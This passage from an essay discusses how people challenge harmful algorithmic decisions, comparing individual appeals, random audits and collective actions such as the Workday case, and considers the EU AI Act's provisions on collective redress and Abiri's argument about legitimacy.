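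By contrast, students in the UK forced the government to withdraw its exam-grading algorithm within the same year. Pi and colleagues compare this with three other quick successes, including a challenge to Stanford University's algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccines. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could see who had caused it, and the institution had a cheap alternative. Public pressure helped, but it was not enough in other cases, such as São Paulo, where a visible coalition opposed facial recognition on the metro. There, most of the harms were still in the future and the authorities had already invested in the system.

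Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affect the outcome of a challenge: how visible and traceable the harm is, whether people form coalitions, what change would cost the institution, whether anyone can enforce a ruling, and how the challengers frame their complaint. They think a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in another. That is plausible, but they identified the factors after seeing how the cases turned out, so the factors still need to be tested on new disputes. They also chose publicly well-documented cases, many of which attracted wide attention, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed. A person whose complaint never reaches the news may do worse.

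### Who should have to find the error

Individual appeals depend on the person with the least information to find the mistake. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 50 applicants because a software fault misread their salaries. At the Medicare Advantage rate, about six would appeal. Even if all six won, the other 44 would remain refused.

An auditor is more likely to find the fault. If the 50 wrong refusals are among 1,000 refusals, an auditor who checks 100 files at random will find about five of them on average, and has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Once she has traced the cause, the bank can correct all 50 cases without waiting for anyone to complain. This takes much less effort from applicants, but it works only if the auditor can compare the bank's records with the payslips, because the recorded salaries alone don't reveal the error.

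Audits also miss evidence that was never in the file, such as a new employment contract. The applicant has to supply that herself, so audits can't replace individual appeals. But it seems unfair to make her responsible for detecting faults that appear only across hundreds of cases. The institution that runs the system should look for those, and someone independent should check that it does.

Collective challenges can force an institution to examine its decisions when it doesn't want to. In the United States, job seekers have brought a collective action alleging that Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejected applicant could hardly show such a pattern from her own case. The court rejected Workday's argument that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. The case is still unresolved, which Pi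 and colleagues attribute partly to the alleged harm being spread over thousands of applicants and many employers.

European law now makes such actions somewhat easier. On 27 July 2026, the Omnibus brought into application Article 110 of the AI Act, which lets approved consumer organisations sue under the Act on behalf of many people. The amended Article 77 also gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documentation through the authorities that enforce the Act. Neither change will help much with credit systems until the main duties start to apply in December 2027.

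Collective action also has drawbacks for individuals. A campaign may choose the cases that best represent a general problem and leave out someone with an unusual complaint. It may also win a better rule years after its members needed the loan or care. A loan applicant whose salary was misread would usually do better with a quick appeal, provided the bank also checks whether the same fault affected others.

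Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues for a process that gives people an impartial second look with published deadlines. Reviewers would have access to what they need, and remedies would correct faulty rules as well as individual outcomes. Abiri's aim is legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that people subject to an institution's power believe it uses that power rightfully. He draws on research showing that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision when an authority gives reasons they can understand and lets them have their say.

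That research also suggests a risk that a polite hearing with a clear explanation could make refused applicants more willing to accept the result, even if it corrects no more errors. Satisfaction surveys would not show whether more errors were being corrected. To find out, a bank would have to give independent reviewers a random sample of refusals, including ones that applicants had accepted, and count how many were wrong.
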